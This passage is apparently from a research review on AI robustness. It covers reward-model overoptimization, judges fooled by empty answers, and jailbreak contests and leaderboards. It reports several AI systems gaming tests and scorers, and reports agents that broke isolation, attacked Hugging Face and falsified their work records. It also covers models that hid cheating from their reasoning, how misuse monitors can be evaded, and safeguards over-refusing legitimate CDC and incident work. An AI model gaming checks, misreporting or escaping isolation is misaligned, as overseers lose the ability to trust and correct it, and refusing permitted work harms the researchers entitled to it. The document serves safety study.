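For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. General progress therefore seems to make models robust to hard questions and unusual photographs, but not to jailbreaks or gradient attacks. Both camps can cite these results if they use "robustness" for different tests.

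A high correlation is a good reason to expect the next, more capable model to score better on the same test, but it does not show that the model will resist new attacks. The questions in ANLI and AdvGLUE were designed to fool models that are now obsolete, whereas attackers would target the new one. The AdvGLUE result is especially weak evidence about attacks, because scores on the unaltered questions had nearly the same correlation with capability (61.7%). A correlation also does not show how robust any model is. If attacks succeeded against every model between 90% and 95% of the time, ranking the models by capability and by robustness could give the same order, and all of them would still be easy to fool.

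The negative correlations should also be read with caution. With 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 30% in either direction about one time in seven. Companies also differ in how much safety training they give their models, which could hide a benefit of capability or create a false one. The tests reused jailbreaks made for other models, so they may miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack would find. Zaremba and colleagues cite this work as evidence that robustness to jailbreaks falls as training compute rises, but the correlations with compute were only −9% to −23%, too weak to show a decline.

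### Results that would settle the question

All the language models in these experiments are much weaker than the best models of 2026. The second Singapore agenda reported in July 2026 that developers had greatly increased the effort attackers need. But developers add safety training and other safeguards as they improve their models, so this increase does not show how much capability contributed.

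A better test would be to give a series of increasingly capable models the same safety training and have skilled attackers design new attacks for each one. If the effort needed for a successful attack rose at least as fast as the compute used to build the models, that would be strong evidence that capability brings robustness. In Go, the equivalent would be a program with no special defences that beat a newly trained attacker, where the attacker's training used 14% as much compute as the program's.

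Sceptics would be right if the effort needed to attack models stayed flat or failed to keep pace as the models improved, particularly on the ambiguous requests where longer reasoning has not helped. Repeating Howe and colleagues' measurement of how attack compute scales with defence compute, on frontier models and with adaptive attacks, would settle which side has the advantage. If the slope were 1 or more, a defender who matched every increase in the attacker's compute would not lose ground. If it stayed below 1 and larger models stopped shifting the line in the defender's favour, attackers would keep gaining.

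## Do training and AI agents exploit the systems that judge them?

Gleave argues for robust helpers on the assumption that training will exploit errors in whatever supplies the rewards. Since 2022, researchers have tested this assumption by training language models against imperfect judges and checking the results independently. In 2026 they also found AI agents searching for ways to fool their judges. This raises the question of whether the judges need to be more robust or the agents need better goals.

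### Too much optimization

To measure how much optimizing for a reward model's score distorts training, researchers need to know how good the answers really are, and human ratings are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which was used to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimized a language model to score well on one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

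They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. In both cases they measured the distance from the original model, d, as the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of drift in the penalty that Gleave discussed. The gold score R followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

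Both curves measure improvement over the original model. Roughly, α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β reflects how much the reward model's errors reduce the improvement as optimization continues.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 in the first curve. The gold score is 1.6 at a distance of 2 and peaks at 2.5 at a distance of 5. It falls back to 1.6 at a distance of 8 and to zero at 10, where the answers are no better than the original model's. Beyond 10, they are worse. In general, the peak comes at α/(2β), so with the same α, halving β doubles both the distance at which the gold score peaks and the improvement at that peak.

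In the second curve, β multiplies only the logarithm of d, so errors do less harm at a given distance. But reinforcement learning also moves the model much further from the original to achieve the same improvement, so the smaller harm at each distance doesn't make it safer.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after drawing up to 1,000 answers per question. The formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, which is better evidence for it than if they had fitted it to those results afterwards.

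Random errors in the reward model would not by themselves explain why the gold score falls. Under simple assumptions, they would make the chosen answers worse than the reward model predicted, as in the optimizer's curse, but more optimization would still raise the gold score somewhat. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a lower β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness.

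This work offers support to both Gleave and Greenblatt. The penalty for drift had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score that the language model could reach at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Greenblatt's remedy, fresh human ratings, looks more promising. If developers update the reward model in k equally spaced rounds, the formula for reinforcement learning implies a gain of βd log k, so going from 10 rounds to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10. Gao and colleagues derived this gain from the curve and did not test it.

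*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also finds that extra data helps slowly. It relates performance to the number of comparisons in the training data, M, and the permitted KL divergence, K:

$$\text{performance} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once K exceeds log M, more optimization doesn't help, and developers need more data. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million would raise the limit by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments in which a gold model with 70 billion parameters judged answers chosen by much smaller reward models.

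Developers cannot avoid the problem by dropping the separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on preference data without one, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fit these algorithms' results well. The study used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality.

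These experiments use a model in place of human raters, so they miss answers that would fool people too. The language models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### Errors in reward models and language model judges

Leading reward models can give high scores to bad answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored badly. They targeted three of the best reward models available. In 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the target, the reward model gave a higher score to an answer that human judges considered worse. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third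 to answers without punctuation.

Ordinary training exposes fewer of these errors. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model for three times as long as was useful, the reward models preferred a worse answer in only 18% to 24% of cases. Deliberate attacks therefore reveal errors that training could expose, but their success rates exaggerate how many it usually exposes.

Developers also use general language models as judges, for instance to check whether an answer to a maths problem matches the correct one. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they found a weakness in this method when one of their training runs collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

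Zhao and colleagues then gave several judges ten such empty answers, some just a punctuation mark or a space. The table shows how often the judges accepted them on questions from a range of subjects.

| Judge | Average over the ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
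| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained to resist | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In both open families, the larger judge did worse than the smaller one, so greater capability did not bring robustness here. The best commercial judges did well, but whether a 4% error rate is safe depends on the task. Training is unlikely to favour a phrase that the judge wrongly accepts 4% of the time if the model honestly solves 30% of the problems, but if it solves only 1%, using the phrase earns more reward than honest attempts.

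### Training judges to resist

The retrained judge in the table learned from 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 additional ones. To make the additional ones, Zhao and colleagues kept only the first sentence of an answer, which usually has little content, and labelled it wrong. The judge then rejected nearly all the empty answers, though none were in its training data, and its verdicts on real answers still closely matched people's.

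*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searched automatically for more short texts that might fool judges. When these texts replaced the whole answer, at least one fooled Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge on 2% to 10% of questions. In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues added the texts to real but wrong solutions, and the judge rejected every solution.

Their most useful experiment tested whether a hardened judge prevents reward hacking during training. They trained language models on two sets of maths problems, with ten runs per set for each version of the judge. With the ordinary judge, five runs collapsed on one set and three on the other because the judge was accepting wrong answers. With the hardened judge, none of the twenty runs collapsed, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Hardening also raised the share of answers that were actually correct from 15.4% to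 19.0% in one comparison. But reward hacking persisted when Li and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, and when they used a different judge.

Adversarial training has helped reward models too. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their successful attacks to a reward model's training data, labelled them as the worse answers, and retrained the model. After two rounds, the same method of attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, though their best results were only slightly better. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. It looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it cannot find an error that both share.

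In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used a much more persistent attacker, which could make hundreds of successive edits to a bad answer and keep those that raised its score. Combining four kinds of adversarial training cut the success rate of simple spelling and word changes from 93% to 63%. Swapping in words that fitted the context still worked 97% of the time, down from 99%, though the attacker needed about 83 edits instead of 49.

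Language models trained with the hardened reward model drifted less from the original model. In head-to-head comparisons with models trained with the ordinary reward model, they won about 46% of the time and lost 39% to 43%, and the rest were ties. The benefit was small, and the judge was another language model, which might have weaknesses of its own. Training with the ordinary reward model also helped, since the resulting models won more than half of their comparisons with the original model and lost about 40%. This supports Greenblatt's view that a reward model can be exploitable and still be useful.

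Adversarial training can also be unstable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) attributes this to the reward model changing while the language model is trained against it.

### Cheating on hand-written tests

Many tasks don't need a learned judge. If a coding assistant has to write a sorting function, a developer can run the function on some lists and reward the assistant when the results are right. These tests contain no learned model for an attacker to fool, but they can have bugs. For example, if the developer always uses the same three lists, a function that just stores the three sorted versions will pass. Developers can fix this by writing better tests and keeping the assistant from seeing or changing them. Adversarial training cannot help because there is no model to train.

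*Countdown-Code* is a test environment that records separately whether an answer passes the tests and whether it is mathematically correct. In experiments with it, models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the examples they imitated contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

Frontier models cheat on tests too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, as far as METR could detect. The estimate therefore depends on how one scores the cheating:

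| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate, but it can only do so when it notices the cheating. A developer who trained a model on such tasks without noticing the cheating would be rewarding the model for it.

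*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a more serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

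Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and could pass only by cheating. They soon worked out how to produce answers in the required form, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They therefore spent much of their effort on making the cheating look legitimate. They also developed ways to falsify the records, and about 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

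The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact non-public information from their report, so later work may change some details. Their findings are still good evidence for Gleave's suggestion that capable systems might themselves look for a judge's weaknesses. In the maths experiments, by contrast, training had only reinforced phrases that happened to work.

### From cheating to wider misalignment

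Gleave and Greenblatt had disagreed about whether rewarding bad behaviour for a while could turn a model against its developers. In a relevant experiment published in late 2025, Anthropic trained language models on coding tasks with tests they could cheat on. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had not released the models or the full details of their training, so they used four open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. They told the models about three ways to cheat. In one version, they described the methods in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. In another, the models learned about the methods from some 70,000 invented articles, papers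 and blog posts. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing coding tests, whether or not the models cheated.

When the methods were in their instructions, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. Even the runs with the most striking misbehaviour had average misalignment rates of only about 4% to 6% across six tests. With the invented documents, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat, and their average rates ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of this misbehaviour came from a single test, in which the model could frame a colleague. One Olmo model did so 65% of the time but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% of cases on any other test.

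Cheating may not explain all of the misalignment. The control version of that Olmo model, trained on the same tasks without the opportunity to cheat, also became slightly more misaligned. In two of the four models, training on the invented documents about cheating increased misalignment before reinforcement learning began, so the documents may have caused some of it. Anthropic had not found this increase in its own experiment.

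Gleave's worry now looks more plausible than it did in 2023, but the effect varies so much between models and training methods that a model that learns to cheat will not necessarily become dangerous in other ways. The two experiments suggest that developers should keep cheating out of training, but because both used faulty coding tests, they do not show that errors in a learned reward model would have the same effect.

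### Stronger judges and hidden cheating

One interpretation of these cases is that judges need to be more robust. Another is that the models have the wrong goals, as the sceptics fear, and that a more robust judge would only teach them to hide those goals.

The maths experiments favour the first interpretation. If the hardened judge had only made the cheating harder to detect, the models should have kept giving wrong answers that it accepted. Li and colleagues checked the answers independently and found more correct ones. Once the empty phrases stopped earning rewards, training no longer reinforced them. The models had shown no sign of a plan to deceive anyone, so there was little deceptive planning that they could have learned to conceal.

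The Hugging Face incident supports the second interpretation. The agents became more deceptive because they expected a strict scorer. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway. A better scorer might have denied them a passing score without making them less willing to cheat.

METR had raised a similar concern in June. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train on the model's written reasoning, because doing so could encourage the model to conceal its intentions. Penalizing drift, a common safeguard, may also encourage concealment. In some of Golechha and colleagues'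 runs, when the penalty was stronger, the model cheated more often without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

Both interpretations could be right at different stages of training. A judge that is sound from the start doesn't reward cheating, so the habit has less chance to develop. If a developer repairs the judge only after a model has learned to cheat, further training might make the model honest or better at cheating, depending on which earns rewards more easily. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model with a sound judge throughout and another with a judge they repaired halfway, then give both a chance to cheat that seemed undetectable. None of these studies made that comparison.

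The impossible tasks in the Hugging Face incident were a separate mistake. Even a perfectly robust scorer would have failed every agent given one, including any that honestly reported that the task could not be done. If developers train models on such tasks, a model that admits it can't do the task never gets a reward, however well the judge detects cheating.

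## Can misuse be prevented while models can still be tricked?

In December 2023 Aidan O'Gara published an essay calling for more research on robustness. He feared that models would soon help people build biological weapons, and nobody knew how to make a model refuse reliably. Ryan Greenblatt replied with a plan for preventing catastrophic misuse without making models harder to trick. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* set it out in full in January 2024. The plan relies on the fact that an attacker has to get past the people and programs watching him as well as trick the model, and has to do it many times.

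### Greenblatt's plan

Greenblatt imagined a small group of would-be bioterrorists, none of them leading experts, using a model as an adviser. He assumed they would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of queries. He proposed that the AI company leave virology and related subjects out of its main model's training data, then check that the model knew little biology. Customers who needed biology would use a separate model after proving their identity, for example with a passport. The identity check would make it hard for a banned user to open a second account and easier for police to find them.

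Several AI monitors would score each exchange with the biology model. One might see only the question, another only the answer, and another a paraphrase. Monitors that don't see the full exchange are harder to trick, but they are also worse at recognizing harmful requests. Human specialists would read the most suspicious exchanges. The company would ban anyone who seemed to be seeking a weapon or attempting a jailbreak, and report suspected terrorists to the FBI.

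Users would also have no chance to practise against the monitors under Greenblatt's plan, because they would first learn that an attempt had failed when they were banned. In most jailbreak research, attackers see each failure and try again.

Cybercrime needs a different version of the plan. The main model has to be good at programming, so the company probably can't keep it from being good at hacking. Identity checks for every customer might also be impractical. But the company could tolerate many more failures. Greenblatt estimated that it might only need to keep harmful queries under about 100,000 to limit the damage to less than $100 million.

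Greenblatt also proposed a test in which specialists in biology and language models, who know the plan in outline, would attempt about 50 varied harmful queries. The plan would pass if the company was very likely to catch them. He accepted that he would be wrong if such teams kept winning no matter what countermeasures the company added.

### How good the monitors have to be

Greenblatt supposed that the monitors flag only 5% of a competent attacker's queries and that the attack takes 100 queries. The chance that they flag at least one is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 harmful queries would be useless as a filter, but it could be good enough to get the attacker banned.

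He also supposed that the monitors wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless queries. For 10 million queries, that means 10,000 human reviews, which would take about 42 hours at 15 seconds each. The specialists in Greenblatt's plan would probably need longer. At ten minutes each, the same reviews would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

O'Gara called the 5% figure the monitors' precision when summarizing the plan, but it is their recall, the share of harmful queries that they flag. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are harmful, and it would be tiny here. If one attacker's 100 queries are among the 10 million, the reviewers receive about five harmful queries along with 10,000 harmless ones. If the reviewers overlook half of the harmful queries they receive, the chance of catching the attacker falls to 92%.

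Greenblatt considered the objection that one of many attackers might succeed by luck. With 200 attackers, the chance that at least one finishes undetected is about 70%. He answered that a company with more than three open FBI investigations should shut the biology model down or make its monitoring much more reliable. The chance that an attacker would succeed before this rule took effect is about 2% if attackers came one at a time, but the rule might take effect too late if they all came in the same month.

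The plan is most sensitive to the number of queries an attack takes. The chance of catching an attack is 79% if it takes 30 queries and 40% if it takes 10. Greenblatt acknowledged that a model might help with a few brilliant answers instead of long tutoring, though he doubted this would help bioterrorists much. One reader objected that some AI systems already outperform experts at narrow tasks such as predicting protein structures, so a future system might make real progress on a weapon from a single question. Greenblatt found the prospect "pretty scary overall", but replied that AI might already have transformed the world by then, and that a company could have a person check every request to such a narrow system.

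### When monitors fail together

The 99.4% figure assumes that each query gives the monitors an independent chance to catch the attacker. But if one attacker in ten has a method that evades every monitor every time, extra queries don't make that attacker any more likely to be caught. The other nine are still caught 99.4% of the time, so the overall catch rate is 0.9 × 99.4%, or about 89%.

In the worst case, the monitors always catch the clumsiest 5% of attackers and never catch anyone else, no matter how many queries they send. The monitors still flag 5% of harmful queries on average, so researchers can learn little about the plan's chances from average recall unless they also measure how failures cluster among attackers.

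Greenblatt expected little clustering because the monitors would vary and attackers would lack practice. But an attacker could build a rough copy of the system from freely available models and practise on that, and Greenblatt wanted the test teams to try this. Attackers could also share a method that works, so he suggested that the company watch jailbreak forums and quickly retrain its monitors on new jailbreaks.

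### What weak monitors cost

O'Gara replied that the plan still depends on automated monitors, so it would be more expensive or less effective if they were easy to fool. To show what automation saves, he calculated the cost of having people read everything. He assumed that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber, who pays $20 a month, sends ten queries a day and that a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each. Those 75 minutes of reading a month would cost $6.25 per user at $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour. He also estimated that reading every Google search would cost about $30 billion a year, or two-thirds of the profit from search.

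Monitors reduce review time only if they can reliably set harmless queries aside. If a weaker monitor had to flag 1% of all queries instead of 0.1% to catch the same 5% of harmful ones, review time would rise from 42 hours to 417.

Greenblatt didn't think the plan needed more robust monitors. O'Gara had pointed to attacks that fooled detectors 50% or even 100% of the time. Greenblatt thought those attackers had probably been able to keep trying, and his plan could still work if attacks evaded detection 95% of the time. O'Gara accepted that monitors of the time could probably meet this standard, but he worried that new attacks, especially on models that process images, would make monitoring harder. Greenblatt suggested that some monitors could ignore the images and read only the model's answers.

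By the end, they disagreed mainly about how much margin for error a company should want. O'Gara pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system. He suggested that researchers simulate one, with a hundred malicious queries hidden among a trillion and a limited budget for human review.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since tested the monitoring part of such a system at scale. Its monitors, called constitutional classifiers, are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's message and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, stopping the answer if it became harmful.

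Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. But the protected system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to sell.

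A revised version of Anthropic's classifiers increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points but raised computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, Claude blocked 14% of jailbreaks on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. This supports Greenblatt's claim that a system can be robust even when the model inside it isn't. Anthropic had trained the classifiers on attempted jailbreaks, which also supports O'Gara's claim that monitors need to be robust.

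In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants tried, spending about 3,700 hours across more than 300,000 chats. The system held for five days. In the last two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight of the challenge's questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

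These contests tested the monitors more severely than Greenblatt's plan would. In the public one, participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In the earlier one, Sharma and colleagues counted people as active only after the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Under Greenblatt's plan, many of those people might already have lost their accounts, but the contests didn't test whether bans and identity checks work.

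In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
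| Separate checks on messages and answers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| A cheap check, then a costly one if needed | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| The same, with a check on the model's internal activity | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

At the last system's refusal rate, 10 million queries would produce about 5,000 refusals, compared with 4.4 million at the 2025 prototype's rate.

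The gain in robustness over the first system in the table is less certain. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But at the first system's rate of failure, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and there is about a 12% chance that they would have produced one or none. Contest results can also overstate a system's robustness. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

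Cunningham and colleagues' last system combines a separate classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores matched the classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. The combination also let fewer attacks through than either part alone. These results support Greenblatt's advice to use monitors of different kinds, although the probe's and classifier's errors were still not fully independent.

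Sharma and colleagues had used the same simplification in a rough estimate of how much their classifiers would hinder an attacker. They assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a weapons project. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row is about 0.6%. This estimate is less reassuring if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, which can be used at every step.

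### Tests across the industry

Anthropic's results cover only its own safeguards, in the fields it defends most heavily. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is broader and covers models released up to October 2025. The institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Breaking one model's biological safeguards took an expert ten minutes with a published method. Doing the same to a model released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new method.

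Protection varied greatly by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute attributes such differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. In data from a public contest, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack.

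That contest was probably the source of the figures in Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, which reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 unnamed models and more than 62,000 harmful results, or about one success in every 29 attempts. A defence that fails this often offers little protection against people who can keep trying, so Greenblatt's plan depends heavily on stopping them.

By July 2026, the gap between companies in resistance to jailbreaks had become very wide. FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations of mostly well-known jailbreak techniques against each of four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of the fields tested, which included chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

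| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The last two models could still be vulnerable despite their zeros. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. It left out attackers who study each refusal and adjust. Persistence has worked in other tests. Researchers at Cisco, a networking company, got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. In late 2026, the security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, according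 to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Greenblatt's calculation covers one company, but an attacker who is banned there can move to another. If several companies sell models that are about equally useful for building a weapon, the public is only as safe as the weakest set of safeguards.

Counting jailbreaks also gives a trivial one the same weight as a catastrophic one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much capability it adds beyond what attackers can already get, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, added capability matters most, and the forum advised against relying on the draft while it collected comments.

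### Bans and refusals in practice

Companies have carried out parts of Greenblatt's plan, but unevenly. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons in the year after summer 2025, and some received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, though the law did not require it to. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A suspension without a report or an identity check is a much weaker deterrent than the one Greenblatt had in mind, because the user can open another account.

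Strict safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. A refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic is negligible for most customers, but the refusals fall mainly on people who work on dangerous subjects for good reasons. Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. When Hugging Face investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents, it used open-weight models for part of the work because Claude's safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack. Greenblatt's separate biology model could reduce this problem by giving verified specialists access that the general public would not have.

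### Open-weight models

Greenblatt, like O'Gara, limited his argument to models that stay on a company's servers. Identity checks, monitors and bans work because every query passes through those servers. If someone downloads a model and retrains it to stop refusing, the developer cannot see what they ask, cut off their access or fix their copy.

NBC News got explicit answers to 97.2% of 250 harmful queries from two open-weight OpenAI models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*. GPT-5, which stays on OpenAI's servers, refused all 20 queries it received, though 20 tests are too few to rule out a 10% failure rate. A smaller model that ChatGPT sometimes used after customers reached their usage limits was tricked 49% of the time, so closed products can also be vulnerable.

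Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the only part of Greenblatt's plan that still applies once someone has downloaded a model. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can work, but considers it unclear how well developers can remove harmful knowledge without losing useful knowledge. Greenblatt argued that companies should not release the parameters of models that make biological weapons much easier to build, at least until society has strong defences against such weapons. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders need them too.

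Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can help. The institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in capability. If that holds, people could download a model within a year that has a dangerous ability companies successfully guard today. The institute still sees value in the delay, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare.

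A related problem is that customers who retrain a closed model might teach it something dangerous that the monitors lack the information to recognize. Greenblatt therefore suggested allowing only large corporate customers to retrain powerful models.

### Agents that read untrusted text

Prompt injection breaks most of the plan's assumptions, even when the model stays on the company's servers. The attacker plants instructions that the victim's agent reads, so the account involved is the victim's. Checking the user's identity therefore reveals nothing about the attacker, and banning the user would punish the victim.

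The attacker may also need only one success. If an agent follows an instruction to send money or forward a password, a reviewer who reads the exchange the next day is too late to stop it. The attacker can practise on their own account with the same product before targeting anyone else.

Vulnerability to prompt injection depends heavily on the model. In Gray Swan's tests, prompt injections took over Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company can add monitors that scan incoming text, but they have to stop the attack before the agent acts. A monitor that catches 5% of attacks could be enough to identify a bioterrorist over 100 queries, but it would let 95% of prompt injections through.

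## Military and intelligence funding of adversarial machine learning

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, started Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a four-year programme on defences against adversarial attacks. DARPA had in mind an enemy who deceives a machine's sensors and classifiers. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced the programme, gives the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's classifier read as a 45 mph speed limit.

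DARPA published its first notice about GARD on 24 January 2019, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It issued the full solicitation on 12 February and told applicants to plan for a start on 1 December. Some press reports, including ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024), date the programme to January 2022. The mistake probably dates from December 2021, when DARPA released GARD's software to the public and MeriTalk reported the release as the programme's launch.

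### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's 2019 solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, describes a field that "now appears increasingly pessimistic" about defence. Researchers had proposed dozens of defences, but each tended to stop only particular attacks. DARPA considered adversarial training promising but slow, and too narrow in the input changes it covered. It wanted defences against whole classes of attack and refused to fund work on defences against specific attacks.

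DARPA also wanted a much wider range of threat models than the standard image problem covered. The attacker might know everything about the model, might only be able to send it queries, or might have no access and rely on adversarial examples made for other models. He might tamper with the training data or the inputs. DARPA emphasised physical attacks, such as stickers on a street sign, because some defences protect only against changes made to a digital image. It required teams to report how much time and computing power their defences used, since some systems have to react immediately.

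DARPA excluded robustness to ordinary noise from GARD, on the grounds that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. It also excluded methods that only detect attacks, and most research on game theory and agents. It excluded attacks on military systems because GARD was basic research on machine learning in general.

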